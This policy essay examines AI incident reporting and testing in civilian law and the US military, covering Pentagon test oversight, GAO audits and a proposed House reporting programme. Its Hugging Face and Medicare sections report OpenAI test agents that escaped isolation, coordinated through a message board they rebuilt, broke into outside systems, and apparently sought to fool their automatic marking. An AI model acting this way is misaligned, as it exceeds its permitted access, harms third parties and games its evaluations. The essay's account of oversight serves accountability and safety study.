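California's SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Developers may also remove details from the safety documents they publish if necessary for national security. A state could not have done much more to cover the military, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal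 government's own operations. A proposed reporting programme for the US military would be separate from these state laws.

As a result, a company that sells the same model to civilian and military customers may have to report a failure in a hospital's copy but have no equivalent duty when an army's copy fails in the same way.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The best test of civilian disclosure so far came in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, without some of the safeguards in its public products. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet, shared information with each other and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in running the test.

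Lemieux and Abouzeid report that an internal team at OpenAI noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but that the company did not respond adequately. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which erased the agents' message board, but the agents set up another four days later.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the breach publicly, on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its systems. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details that OpenAI had found. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI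 accidental attack*, explains that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face had published a detailed technical account by 28 July, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published an outside investigation the same day.

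Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) took no payment from OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had more freedom than a contractor who may not speak publicly, but much less than the NTSB has after an air crash. They could not examine why the May warnings had led to no action or whether the repairs would work.

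### The Medicare portal

About three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

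| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian time) |
|---|---|---|
| The agents broke in | 10–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The victim knew of the breach | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| The public knew | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Late September |
| Others published a detailed account | By 28 July (Hugging Face); 26 August (METR and Redwood) | 23 November (government documents) |

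OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face incident, and it waited about four weeks to notify the government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Kwon also apologised and said the company would now notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

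These laws did not govern OpenAI's notice to Australia, but the four weeks it took is longer than any of them allows. The 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's internal record of it would not count toward their deadlines, because the company apparently did not yet know about the breach. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. That would address those 54 days, which were the larger part of the Medicare delay.

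The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and the agency that runs Medicare did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. On 18 September, the agency's head of cybersecurity told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Civilian officials can evidently want to control the timing of bad news even when they have no classified weapon to protect. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes its account of these events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released at a senator's request.

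### A young system that outsiders can correct

Civil aviation remains a much better model for armed forces than civilian AI. Most of the AI reporting laws are new or not yet fully in force, and the public record depends heavily on what developers notice and choose to disclose. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. The company is now searching some 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, using about 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Only OpenAI holds these records, so no one else can search them.

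There is no agreed count of incidents either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents involving several developers' agents by the time it called for independent investigations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refers to 80 known incidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. These figures count different things, and none measures how often incidents occur.

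Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office says the full scale of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the incidents, and that every major laboratory faces the same challenge. No court has ruled on the dispute yet, but the state can demand answers from the company.

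Outsiders have already changed what people know about the Hugging Face breach. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents joined the attack, but METR and Redwood found about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI (2026) first said the agents were looking for the answers to their test. In the METR and Redwood investigation, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face's own analysis is closer to OpenAI's first explanation, so the question remains open. The difference matters for repairs, since hiding the answers more securely would not stop an agent that wants to fool the marker.

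Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to revise its account of a different set of incidents. In July it disclosed that its models had reached real organisations' systems during three hacking exercises, and described the cause as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour. Its evidence included the models' written statements that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had found a fourth incident and concluded that this reasoning was biased towards a convenient answer. Anthropic corrected its own account publicly, so other developers could learn from it.

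Outside researchers have discovered some failures without a developer's help. Researchers at Transluce, an independent AI laboratory, examined public records of web activity and found agents probing public data providers for weaknesses after ordinary requests had failed. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe signs of this pattern as early as March, two months before the first warnings that OpenAI has acknowledged. Transluce could find the evidence because the agents had left traces on the open internet. If an agent behaved the same way on a classified military network, only people with clearances could see its traces.

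## Who can test a military AI system from outside, and what are they allowed to see?

Transluce did not need permission to study OpenAI's agents, but anyone who wants to test a military system has to get almost everything from the military, including permission to talk about the results. "Outside" testers are therefore usually people who do not answer to those who build or buy the system, though they may well have security clearances and work in the Pentagon.

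To find a fault and get someone to fix it, a tester needs roughly five things:

| What a tester needs | What it is for | What secrecy does to it |
|---|---|---|
| The system itself | Trying things its builders did not think of | Excludes people without clearance; a compartment also excludes cleared testers who are not on its list |
| Its logs | Finding out why it failed | Logs of a secret mission are usually as secret as the mission |
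| Realistic operating data | Testing it on what it will meet in use, such as smoke, decoys and jamming | Real sensor footage is often classified, so outsiders must use public substitutes |
| Knowledge of threats | Imitating what an enemy would try | Intelligence about an enemy's methods can be more secret than the weapon |
| The right to report | Letting other people act on the finding | The finding takes on the markings of the facts in it |

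A tester who has a system but cannot reproduce the conditions it will be used in can miss its most important fault. The Pentagon bought Switchblade attack drones quickly under Replicator, a programme to put large numbers of drones into service. Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the drones underperformed in Ukraine because limited early testing had left them unprepared for the electronic jamming there. Secrecy can also keep testers from reproducing such conditions, though Steckler does not blame it in this case.

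### The Pentagon's independent test office

The official with the best access is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Operational testing means trials by ordinary users in realistic conditions, as opposed to a developer's own tests. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022), Pentagon officials and congressional auditors had also exposed rigged tests and falsified reports.

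The armed services run most of the tests themselves. The director approves the plans for major weapons, examines the results and gives the defence secretary and Congress a separate assessment. Under the statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 10 Armed Forces*, the director is independent of the officials who buy and develop weapons, and the services must promptly report the results of all their operational tests. It also entitles the director to any Pentagon records the director considers necessary. On paper, the office can therefore see nearly everything listed in the table.

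Its independence matters because the people doing the tests "ultimately answer to the service", as Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, puts it in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* He argues that service leaders have reasons to want a weapon in use quickly.

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, which he estimated would save $300 million a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The unit figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 posts in January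 2026. Nine of these were in the team that assesses cybersecurity, which had five the previous June.

The office also oversees fewer weapons. According to GAO, the office's oversight list had 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Press counts based on the published lists differ. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025), for example, reports a fall from 251 to 152. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The programmes that lost operational test oversight include the Army's new rifle, the XM7. Failures of an earlier rifle had helped lead to the office's creation some four decades before.

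The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops. These staff have an interest in the size of their office, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had failed because of the cuts. But it did find gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the kind of jamming that caused problems for the Switchblades.

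Two of the practical problems GAO found are directly relevant to secret systems. Hegseth's order ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit contractor that manages the Pentagon's raw test data, and for about two months staff could not get into the central collection. The reorganisation also restricted their access to the secure rooms where people may read the most sensitive files, which officials need even if they have the right clearance and a legal right to the records. A letter of 12 August 2026 from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that this restriction made it harder to oversee classified work.

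GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes, because it is unclear whether current law does. The same question arises for the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for new weapons that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO noted a concern that the services might be using the route to avoid operational testing. The count does not show how many of the other 95 or so efforts contain AI, but new drones and software are obvious candidates for a faster route.

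A shortage of testing staff does more damage in a secret programme than in an open one. If a civilian regulator misses a fault in a product, customers, academics and journalists may still find it. Outsiders cannot examine a targeting system in a classified compartment, so a fault that the few cleared testers miss will probably remain until the system is in use.

The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation. This might not be a big change, because the services already test their own equipment. The effect would depend largely on whether the independent test office kept these systems on its oversight list. If it did not, the officer in charge of promoting robots might also be the main judge of how well they work.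 Negotiators had not agreed the final bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* described the talks.

### Twenty-five years of reports

Each year the test office publishes an unclassified report on the weapons it has examined. On 30 July 2026 its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of these reports. Readers now need a Common Access Card, a Pentagon identity card that requires an FBI background check. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes the reports and GAO's yearly assessment as the public's main unclassified sources on major weapons.

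The Pentagon said it restricted access to the reports because adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered, harmless facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. It added that "defence partners" could still read them, which probably includes an engineer at a large contractor but not a university researcher, a journalist or an engineer at a start-up without a defence contract.

Critics say the removal is illegal under two statutes. One requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report that can circulate without controls. The other requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports that it must by law send to Congress. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bloomberg that he could not see how officials could get around such plain language without involving Congress. In its published explanation, the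 Pentagon cites security and does not address this legal argument.

The removal was also incomplete. In August POGO, as the group is known, found that many of the files were still on the same Pentagon website and that officials had removed only the links. It copied the files into its own archive. A Pentagon official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not deny that the old addresses worked. An adversary could have downloaded the reports at any time since 2000, so restricting the old ones can protect little. Restricting future reports would have more effect, and the official would not say whether the public will be able to read those.

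Officials seem to have changed their minds quickly. The most recent of the reports, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), came out in March. A July copy of DOT&E's *Publications* page linked to a list of the programmes under oversight. Officials had approved that list for public release on 21 May, ten weeks before the removal, but the public link to it is now gone too.

In their August letter, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to say by 26 August what analysis the decision was based on and when the reports would be public again. At the end of that month, readers still needed a card reader to access the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). At her 2025 nomination hearing, Henninger had promised Warren that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

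The Pentagon has done this before, taking the reports off its website after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it later reversed the decision. Tom Christie, who directed the office at the time, later told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking had been "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He favoured putting the reports back to hold weapons programmes to account.

In the second attempt, in the winter of 2021–22, Raymond O'Toole, then the acting director, put the sensitive details in a separate edition for Congress and the defence secretary, to keep them from adversaries. This edition was marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI). Grazier obtained and published it, so outsiders could compare it with the public edition and get a better idea of what readers lose than the first attempt had given them.

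Military Times' *Pentagon says it will reopen weapons testing reports to public* (2023) describes some differences between what the public and restricted editions said about the F-35 fighter. The public edition disclosed that the aircraft had faults that needed software changes. The restricted edition also located those faults in communication and navigation, cybersecurity, and targeting technology. It gave the number of aircraft ready to fly missions and showed which variants did better. An enemy would like to know all of this, so O'Toole had a reasonable case. But an engineer working on navigation software for another aircraft would learn much more from the restricted edition than from a general statement about software faults, which would hardly help.

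The Pentagon dropped the two-edition system in January 2023 under pressure from Congress and campaigners, who could object because they knew that something was missing.

### What auditors can find and what they can publish

GAO's auditors have clearances. They read the results of other people's tests and interview the officials responsible, but they do not attack weapons themselves. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), they reviewed what Pentagon test teams had found when they tried to hack weapons still in development. Between 2012 and 2017, the teams found that nearly every weapon they tested had weaknesses that could defeat its mission.

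The attacks were often simple. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made users' screens display an instruction to insert two quarters to continue. Operators often failed to notice the intruders. GAO thought the known weaknesses were only a fraction of the total, because testers had not examined every programme and had worked for days or weeks, whereas a determined enemy could spend months.

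Programme officials nevertheless told GAO that they believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed test results as unrealistic. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses that testers had found in an earlier assessment of its system. Secrecy cannot explain that failure, because the people responsible for the system had the test results.

Secrecy helps explain why other programmes did not learn from the results. Officials told GAO that classification made it hard to share information about weaknesses and threats. If an enemy attacked a weapon through its software, even the office in charge of that weapon might never learn the details, because intelligence agencies could classify them above its staff's clearance.

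GAO had to leave out the names of the weapons to publish its findings. An engineer could learn from the report that weak passwords were common, but not whether a particular component had failed. Still, Congress could see a pattern that no single test report could have shown, and leaving out the names protected the systems from attackers. The weaknesses were conventional and did not involve AI. A team testing an AI targeting aid would need different techniques, but it would deal with the same officials and the same limits on sharing information.

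A 2021 follow-up by GAO found some progress, including more cybersecurity testing, but three of the five weapons programmes it examined had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Without those requirements, a contractor may have no duty to fix the flaws a test team later finds, which makes them expensive to fix.

On 25 June 2026, GAO completed its annual review of F-35 production and modernisation, *Update on Production and Modernization Efforts*. Pentagon officials decided that the review contained controlled unclassified information (CUI) and blocked its release. This was the first time in more than 20 years of such reviews, according to South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). The F-35 has a pilot and is not autonomous, but it depends on software that has repeatedly delayed the programme.

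American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report* says the Pentagon did not specify which information was too sensitive to release. A redacted version went only to members of the four congressional defence committees, according to Kommersant's *Пентагон впервые за 20 лет запретил публиковать отчет по истребителям F-35*, a Russian account of Bloomberg's reporting. Because the report is not classified, officials did not have to claim that releasing it would damage national security. A Republican congressional aide told Military Times in 2023 that the rules for information classified Secret and above were clear, but that there was "no rhyme or reason" for controlled unclassified information.

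Other public reports make the decision to withhold the review harder to interpret. In 2026, GAO published a separate review of how the Pentagon maintains the F-35. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* cites it as showing that only one in four of the jets could perform all their missions, partly because the Air Force had accepted new aircraft whose software was not ready. Publishing that finding disclosed a serious weakness to any enemy. The withheld review may well contain something worse, but only the small group that has read it can check.

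GAO can also separate the sensitive parts of its work from the rest. When it audited U.S. munitions stocks, it produced a classified report and a public one, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Needs Overarching Munitions Plan, GAO Says*. The Pentagon has not explained why the F-35 review could not have a public version too.

Foreign air forces also fly the F-35. *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) found in September that the British government had not seen the review. Canada plans to buy the aircraft, and its defence department refused to tell Pugliese whether it had received a copy (*Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?*, 2026). Both countries have other sources of information, including the American office that runs the programme for all its customers, but Britain lacks an assessment by someone who is not selling the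 aircraft.

### Invited outsiders

The Pentagon sometimes invites a larger group of people to red-team its AI systems, which means deliberately trying to make them fail. This often takes more imagination than equipment, because a tester can discover a lot by typing unusual requests into a language model. A more varied group of testers is likely to find more kinds of failure.

In January 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot it had run with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military's medical services tested three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising doctors' notes and answering medical questions. They recorded more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases, which the office planned to turn into standard tests for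 future products.

Some of the 800 findings may be duplicates or harmless, but the number suggests that people who know a job can quickly produce many examples of how a general tool might fail at it. A doctor will notice a missing drug allergy in a summary that looks fine to a programmer. Similarly, an artillery officer or a drone pilot might notice mistakes that a software tester would miss.

The pilot was easy to open to outsiders because little of it was secret. The models were commercial, the medical tasks were hypothetical, and testers did not need to know anything about an enemy. Even so, most of the testers came from the military's own health system. The Pentagon had gone further in 2024, when it let members of the public compete for prizes by finding biases in an open-source chatbot. Neither exercise involved a weapon or a tool for choosing targets.

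DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wants to test military AI under conditions much closer to those of the battlefield. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a model red team that can attack the AI in military systems, including autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that are close to entering service. The attacks it plans to study include corrupting training data, placing patterns on real objects to confuse image recognition, and stealing a copy of the AI model.

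DARPA started SABER because researchers had shown many attacks on AI in laboratories, but the Pentagon had no established way to find out whether they would work in the field. SABER's results could fill that gap, at least for officials. The government selects and pays the programme's specialists and can control what they publish. A fault they find in one drone will help the builder of another only if an official decides to pass it on.

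Selected outsiders have tested parts of a weapon before. In August 2019 the US Air Force let seven vetted hackers attack a device that collects data from the F-15 fighter in flight. Joseph Marks reported in the Washington Post that they found serious weaknesses, including some that the same group had found the previous November and the Air Force had not fixed. The device did not contain AI, and the hackers had only that component, not a whole aircraft. But the exercise took place at a hacking conference and a newspaper covered it without any obvious harm to the F-15, so a weapon does not have to be completely closed to outsiders.

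Mistakes have the greatest consequences in AI systems that help to choose targets, but no publicly known exercise has let a broad group of outsiders test one with realistic data and then discuss what went wrong. The medical pilot had a broad group of testers but involved no weapons, and SABER tests military systems with a small, selected team.

### Would cleared testers know more?

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that such an exercise would be a poor way to test a weapon. A cleared red team can use real sensor data and read intelligence on what Russia or China would try. It can also describe a working attack in full, whereas a public account of how to hide a missile launcher from an American targeting system would give an enemy the method. Evidence from 2018 supports this argument, since Pentagon teams, not volunteers, found the alarming weaknesses in GAO's report.

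People inside the military can also find failures that a system's engineers have missed. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former soldier, describes how a squad of eight US Marines tested a robot that was supposed to detect approaching people. Engineers spent six days training it on the Marines as they walked around. On the seventh day, the Marines had to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a small fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. The Marines could expose this failure without an outside laboratory because they had the chance to behave in ways the engineers had not expected.

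A well-staffed, security-cleared team is probably the best choice for finding faults in a particular weapon, but it is less clear that its findings will lead to repairs. Officials could dismiss test results in 2018 partly because few people would ever hear about it, and the team that reported 20 weaknesses could not appeal to the public when the programme fixed only one. Outsiders do not guarantee repairs either, as the F-15 hackers discovered, but the hackers could at least tell a reporter that the old faults were still there.

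The argument also assumes that the cleared teams exist and have enough staff. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, accepts that testing can be slow and costly, and thinks some testing of cheap drones can be done in the field, with quick updates, as it has been in Ukraine. He still advises the Pentagon to invest in red-teaming, and warns that deep cuts to its testing capacity could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use AI. A government could defend keeping outsiders away from its weapons by pointing to a strong internal inspector, but between May 2025 and July 2026 the Pentagon cut its inspector's staff and then restricted the reports that outsiders could use to judge the inspector's work.

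## What happens inside a military when an AI system fails?

Once a system is in service, its users see far more of its behaviour than any test team did. Their response to a failure depends largely on whether it caused damage or injury. Armed forces have long-established procedures for crashes and injuries, but much weaker ones for a computer that gives a wrong answer. Much of the public evidence about this gap in the US military comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress.

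### From the operator to the safety centre

Suppose a large drone crashes on an American base. The crew tell their commander, who secures the wreckage and calls in the unit's safety officer. The safety officer estimates the damage and enters the event in a database that the service's safety centre can read. If the crash is serious, a safety board investigates under the privilege that protects witnesses. The safety centre then tracks the board's recommendations and can warn other units that fly the same drone. The services have separate safety centres. Congress created a Joint Safety Council in the defence act for 2022 to make their data and standards more consistent.

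The safety officer's estimate matters because the Pentagon sorts accidents, which it calls mishaps, by injury and cost. These thresholds took effect in October 2019:

| Class | Injury | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death or permanent total disability | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft (except smaller drones, which count by cost) |
| B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital | $600,000 to $2.5 million |
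| C | An injury that costs someone at least a day's work | $60,000 to $600,000 |
| D | A lesser injury that still needs treatment | $25,000 to $60,000 |

Class A mishaps get the fullest investigations. This is a sensible way to ration investigators, but an accident's severity is a poor guide to how much people could learn from it. In 2025, a Navy drone boat capsized its support boat. If nobody was hurt and the repairs were cheap, the accident would have ranked near the bottom of the scale, but other builders of drone boats would still want to know why it happened.

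A wrong recommendation may not appear on the mishap scale. If a targeting aid labels an ambulance as a missile launcher and an analyst notices, nobody is hurt and nothing needs repair, so there is no mishap to classify. If nobody notices and an aircraft destroys the ambulance, the aircraft and the bomb have both worked normally. The Pentagon ordinarily treats deaths from a deliberate strike as civilian harm, which has its own procedures, and not as a safety mishap. Under a 2023 Pentagon instruction, commands assess whether American forces more likely than not harmed civilians. An assessor can answer that question without learning which software version suggested the target.

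The analyst has other ways to report the error. The services accept reports of hazards and near misses, maintenance staff can report defective equipment to the office that bought it, and software companies usually have a help desk. But the help desk might correct this one label without telling the safety centre or another command that uses the same tool. Reporting channels also achieve little if people don't use them. The Army helicopter crews near Washington had filed no hazard reports in the year before the 2025 collision.

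An AI system's mistakes can also be harder to notice than a mechanical failure, such as a drone losing a propeller. An analyst who accepts fifty recommendations in a morning cannot know that one was wrong unless someone later compares them with what was really there. The comparison takes time, and the intelligence that reveals the mistake may be more highly classified than the tool.

### What happened to reports of cyber incidents

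The Pentagon already collects reports of cyber incidents, a kind of failure that often leaves equipment undamaged. In *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), GAO counted more than 12,000 of them since 2015. The Pentagon had one process for all incidents and another for critical ones, and had fully implemented neither. Many entries in its database were incomplete, often lacking even the date of discovery. Officials could not always show that they had told the right leaders about critical incidents.

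GAO's explanation was that the Pentagon had not made any organisation responsible for checking that people reported incidents properly, and had not decided whether to tell all the relevant offices about certain incidents at defence contractors.

Blank fields on internal forms do more damage in a closed system, although classification does not explain why people leave them blank. Hugging Face could publish its own account of the attack by OpenAI's agents, but nobody outside the military can fill in a missing date in a Pentagon database. Without that date, analysts cannot work out how long the intruders went unnoticed. Reports about AI would probably have the same problem unless someone had the job of sending incomplete ones back.

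### Lessons that nobody had to collect

When one Pentagon office buys an AI tool, it learns things that could help the next buyer. It may discover that the contract gives it no right to the system's data, or that it should have demanded a particular test. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined whether agencies pass on such lessons. The auditors studied 13 purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon, and read 44 contracts and agreements.

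The White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned through an online collection. Officials at four agencies told GAO that they were not ready to do so because their policies did not require anyone to collect lessons. The four were the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for much of the government. Most of what the last three do is not secret, and they had the same problem as the Pentagon, so secrecy is unlikely to be the main cause here. All four agreed to change their policies.

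Secrecy affected how the auditors chose their cases. They found most of the civilian examples in public lists of AI projects and in news reports. For the Pentagon, they had to work with officials to review a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. A university researcher repeating the study could start with the same public lists for the civilian agencies but could not see the Pentagon's list.

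The budget office's guidance also does not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes weapons and intelligence tools. Even if the Pentagon contributes to the shared collection, the collection will probably cover its office software much better than its targeting aids.

Contract terms can decide whether anyone is able to investigate a failure in the field. Agencies told GAO that they sometimes buy AI as a service, in which the company runs the system and supplies the outputs. The company may then hold the logs that a military investigator needs. An office that did not ask for access to the logs when it signed the contract has to negotiate for it after the failure.

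### Ten projects and a council that stopped meeting

In October 2026 GAO looked more directly at how the Pentagon supervises its AI. The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". A 2021 memorandum gives it six tenets, on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the services and defence agencies are supposed to carry it out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026.

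GAO surveyed officials from ten parts of the Pentagon about one project each. According to NPR's account, carried by KJZZ, six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets.

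The ten projects are fewer than 3 per cent of the 378, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes clear that they were selected cases, so the survey does not show that 30 per cent of the Pentagon's AI will go unmonitored. Officials were also describing their own projects, and a team that has identified risks may be more careful than one that has found none. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, since an official on a project would ideally know who will watch for its failures, although early-stage projects may decide this later.

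The report has firmer evidence about how parts of the Pentagon communicate. A Responsible AI Working Council is supposed to bring them together to discuss common problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. During that time, four parts of the department had difficulties that they thought more collaboration could have eased. Air Force officials, for example, struggled to get practices from colleagues elsewhere while setting up their own oversight system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings.

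The council has met again since, but had no charter setting out its purpose or how often it should meet. The division that runs the programme had filled three of its ten posts. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing, but had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

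All of this could have happened without secrecy. The people who missed the meetings could presumably have discussed a good deal without breaking classification rules. Relaxing those rules would not by itself get a lesson to a colleague who has no meeting to attend and no one to call.

In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risks of going too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. His argument has some merit if a rival is gaining an advantage and early use reveals faults that tests would miss. But it depends on someone recording those faults and telling other users. A military that accepts more errors to move faster therefore needs a better reporting system than one that waits.

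### The House proposal

In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives proposed an AI incident reporting system for the whole Pentagon. The proposal is section 1501 of the text published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, part of the annual bill that sets defence policy. The law firm Wiley called it the first of its kind in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) and said that no existing federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents.

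The defence secretary would have to appoint an official to receive reports, look for patterns and send out alerts. Four kinds of event would count as an incident:

- The system causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security.
- It operates outside the safety, legal or mission limits that someone has approved for it.
- It makes a mission materially less effective or reliable, either in real use or in a realistic test.
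- It behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The official would also receive reports of vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could cause trouble later.

These definitions would cover many of the events that the mishap classes leave out. The fourth kind is a near miss, so an analyst who rejected the AI's label for the ambulance could report the error even though nothing was damaged. If the analyst accepted the label and an aircraft struck the ambulance, the event would probably fall under the first kind. People might still disagree about whether the AI caused the harm, because a human approved the target.

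The broad definitions could cause a different problem. Language models often make small mistakes. If users reported every one, the official would need a large staff to read the reports, but if they reported only the mistakes that seemed important, the official might miss a pattern of small errors across many commands. NASA employs specialists to sift its reports from pilots. The House text would require the Pentagon to borrow practices from established safety-reporting programmes but does not specify a staff or a budget.

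Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected process, and the Pentagon could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley points out that this may not fully reassure contractors. If investigators found other evidence of a mistake, the Pentagon could presumably act on it. The clause restrains only the Pentagon, so it would not stop a company from dismissing an engineer who reported a fault in its product. Other federal law protects contractors' employees who disclose certain serious dangers, but not every software error would qualify.

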